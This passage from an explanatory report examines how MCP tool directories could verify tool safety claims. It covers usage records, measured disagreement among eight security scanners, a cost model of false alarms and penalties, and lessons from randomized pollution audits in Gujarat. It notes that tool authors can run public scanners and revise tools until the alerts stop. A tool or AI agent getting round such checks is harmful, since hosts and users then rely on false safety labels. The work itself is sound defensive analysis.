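Tang and colleagues suggest countering inflated descriptions with records of real use. A platform that runs tools can see what they return and could publish this next to their descriptions. The researchers already had such a record from setting up their own market, where they used fixed rules, not a language model, to check whether each result concerned the right target and contained a valid value. A buyer who saw the record would know that the contact database could answer none of the questions.

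A server can't behave better on recorded calls than it does for its users, because the recorded calls are its users' calls. A server's author could still pad the record by calling the tool repeatedly, so the platform should count distinct users as well as calls. The official MCP registry can't keep such records because calls don't pass through it. Hosts handle the calls and could pool their findings, but their logs contain users' private data.

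Records are also more useful for checking what a tool returns than what it does to the user's data. To catch a file-deleting tool marked read-only, the platform has to run it in a sandbox and log what it changes. Even then, the record only helps users who come after the first victim.

### Eight scanners that rarely agree

Automatic scanners cost far less than human reviewers, and several companies offer one for MCP servers. In *Rethinking MCP Security* (July 2026), An, Wu and colleagues tested how reliable these scanners are. They got 37,288 servers running and scanned them with eight public tools on default settings.

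Of the servers, 96.89% were flagged by at least one of the eight scanners, but none were flagged by all eight. One scanner flagged 0.54% of the servers it analysed, while another flagged 80%. On average, two scanners both flagged only 15.66% of the servers that at least one of them flagged. The highest overlap for any pair was 47.8%.

Two reviewers then examined 685 alerts from 100 flagged servers, reading the code and running the tools where they could. They accepted an alert only if it pointed to a concrete vulnerability. On average, 45.53% of a scanner's alerts were right. To measure what the scanners missed, the researchers used 38 servers with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and the average scanner caught 24.17% of those it could analyse. Both averages count one scanner, A.I.G, twice, once for its mode that reads code and once for its mode that calls the server.

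| Scanner | Servers it flagged | Alerts that were right | Known vulnerable servers it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPScan | 80% | 46% | 74% |
| A.I.G, reading code | 43% | 57% | 47% |
| Agent-Scan | 46% | 28% | 50% |
| A.I.G, calling the server | 61% | 10% | 6% |
| mcp-gateway | 3% | 97% | 0% |

The scanner with the most accurate alerts caught none of the known vulnerable servers. Scanners that read source code generally did better than those that relied on a tool's description or on trial calls. Some scanners reported a leak of credentials just because a tool had an input called "token". An and colleagues used the same language model for every scanner that needs one, so a scanner might do better with another model. The sample of 38 servers is also small.

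Scanners of agent skills disagree too. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners gave conflicting results on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

Scanners are more accurate when they look for something narrow. When Kraishan checked his own scanner's alerts by hand, 93% of those about software packages without a fixed version were correct, compared with only 17% of those about command injection, which depends on how the program later uses a value. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched for specific vulnerable code patterns, and its alerts were correct for 37 of 41 sampled servers. None of these scanners was built to find false annotations. Software might do well at checking whether a "read-only" tool contains a delete command, because that check is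 fairly narrow, but these studies didn't test it.

### When honest authors set off the alarm

False alarms waste reviewers' time, and they also change what authors do if an alert leads to a penalty. Let z be the chance that a check wrongly flags a safe tool. Its author gains g from a truthful label with probability 1 − z and loses F with probability z, so the label is worth having only if

z < g / (g + F).

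The same threshold applies to honest authors and liars. With a gain of $500 and a deposit of $9,500, the check has to catch liars more than 5% of the time and accuse honest authors less than 5% of the time.

Suppose all 1,000 tools in the running example carry the label "safe", and a scanner performs as MCPScan did: it catches 74% of unsafe tools, and 46% of its alerts are correct. It flags 74 of the 100 unsafe tools and 87 (9.7%) of the 900 safe ones. An honest author loses about $470 on average by labelling a safe tool truthfully. Honest authors and liars both drop the label, and hosts go back to asking about every tool.

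A scanner with the average rates would do less damage. It would flag 24 unsafe tools and 28 safe ones, so an honest author would face a 3.1% chance of a false accusation and would keep the label. The other scanner would catch more liars but would also drive honest authors away. These numbers are only illustrative, because the share of correct alerts depends on how common unsafe tools are, and the scanners were checking for other faults.

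A smaller penalty would help. With the first scanner, a penalty between about $176 and $4,670 would deter a vendor who would gain $500 from lying, while an honest vendor with the same gain would keep the label. An honest hobbyist who gains $20 from the label would drop it if the penalty were above $187. Running all eight scanners and penalising any alert would be much worse, since nearly every server was flagged by at least one of them.

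Hosts can't simply trust the tools that pass, either. If the directory removes the label from all 161 tools that the first scanner flags, 26 of the remaining 839 (3.1%) are unsafe, which is still above the host's 2% threshold.

A better use of the scanner is to decide which tools a person reviews. Reviewing the 161 flagged tools at $200 each costs $32,200, compared with $200,000 for all 1,000. Honest authors then lose their deposit only if the reviewer is also wrong. The directory should also review a random sample of the tools that pass, because anyone can run a public scanner before publishing and revise a tool until the alerts stop. Deliberate liars will therefore probably set off fewer alerts than careless authors.

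### Who audits the auditor?

Reviewers can also be dishonest or lazy, especially if the people they review choose and pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat introduced such a system for industrial pollution in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential hired private auditors, who were supposed to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

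*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the regulator let the researchers change the auditing system for a random half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors were paid between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched those from the repeat visits.

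Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the figure was 59% in repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

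The plants also responded, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which were severe mainly for plants far over the limit, so other plants had little to fear from more honest reports.

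The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the repeat visits might eventually collude with the auditors.

A tool directory could copy most of this by assigning reviewers at random, paying them from a common fund and having someone else repeat a fifth of their reviews. For the 45 reviews in the earlier example, that means nine repeats and a total cost of $10,800, far below the $180,000 for reviewing everything.

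Repeat reviews would expose a lazy reviewer less often than they did in Gujarat, where many plants were over the limit. If only 1% of labelled tools are unsafe and a reviewer approves all 45 without looking, there is a 91% chance that the nine repeat reviews find no mistakes. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution from David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The directory could secretly include five test servers with false labels among the 45. A reviewer who approved everything would then get at least five wrong, and an honest reviewer would always have something to find.
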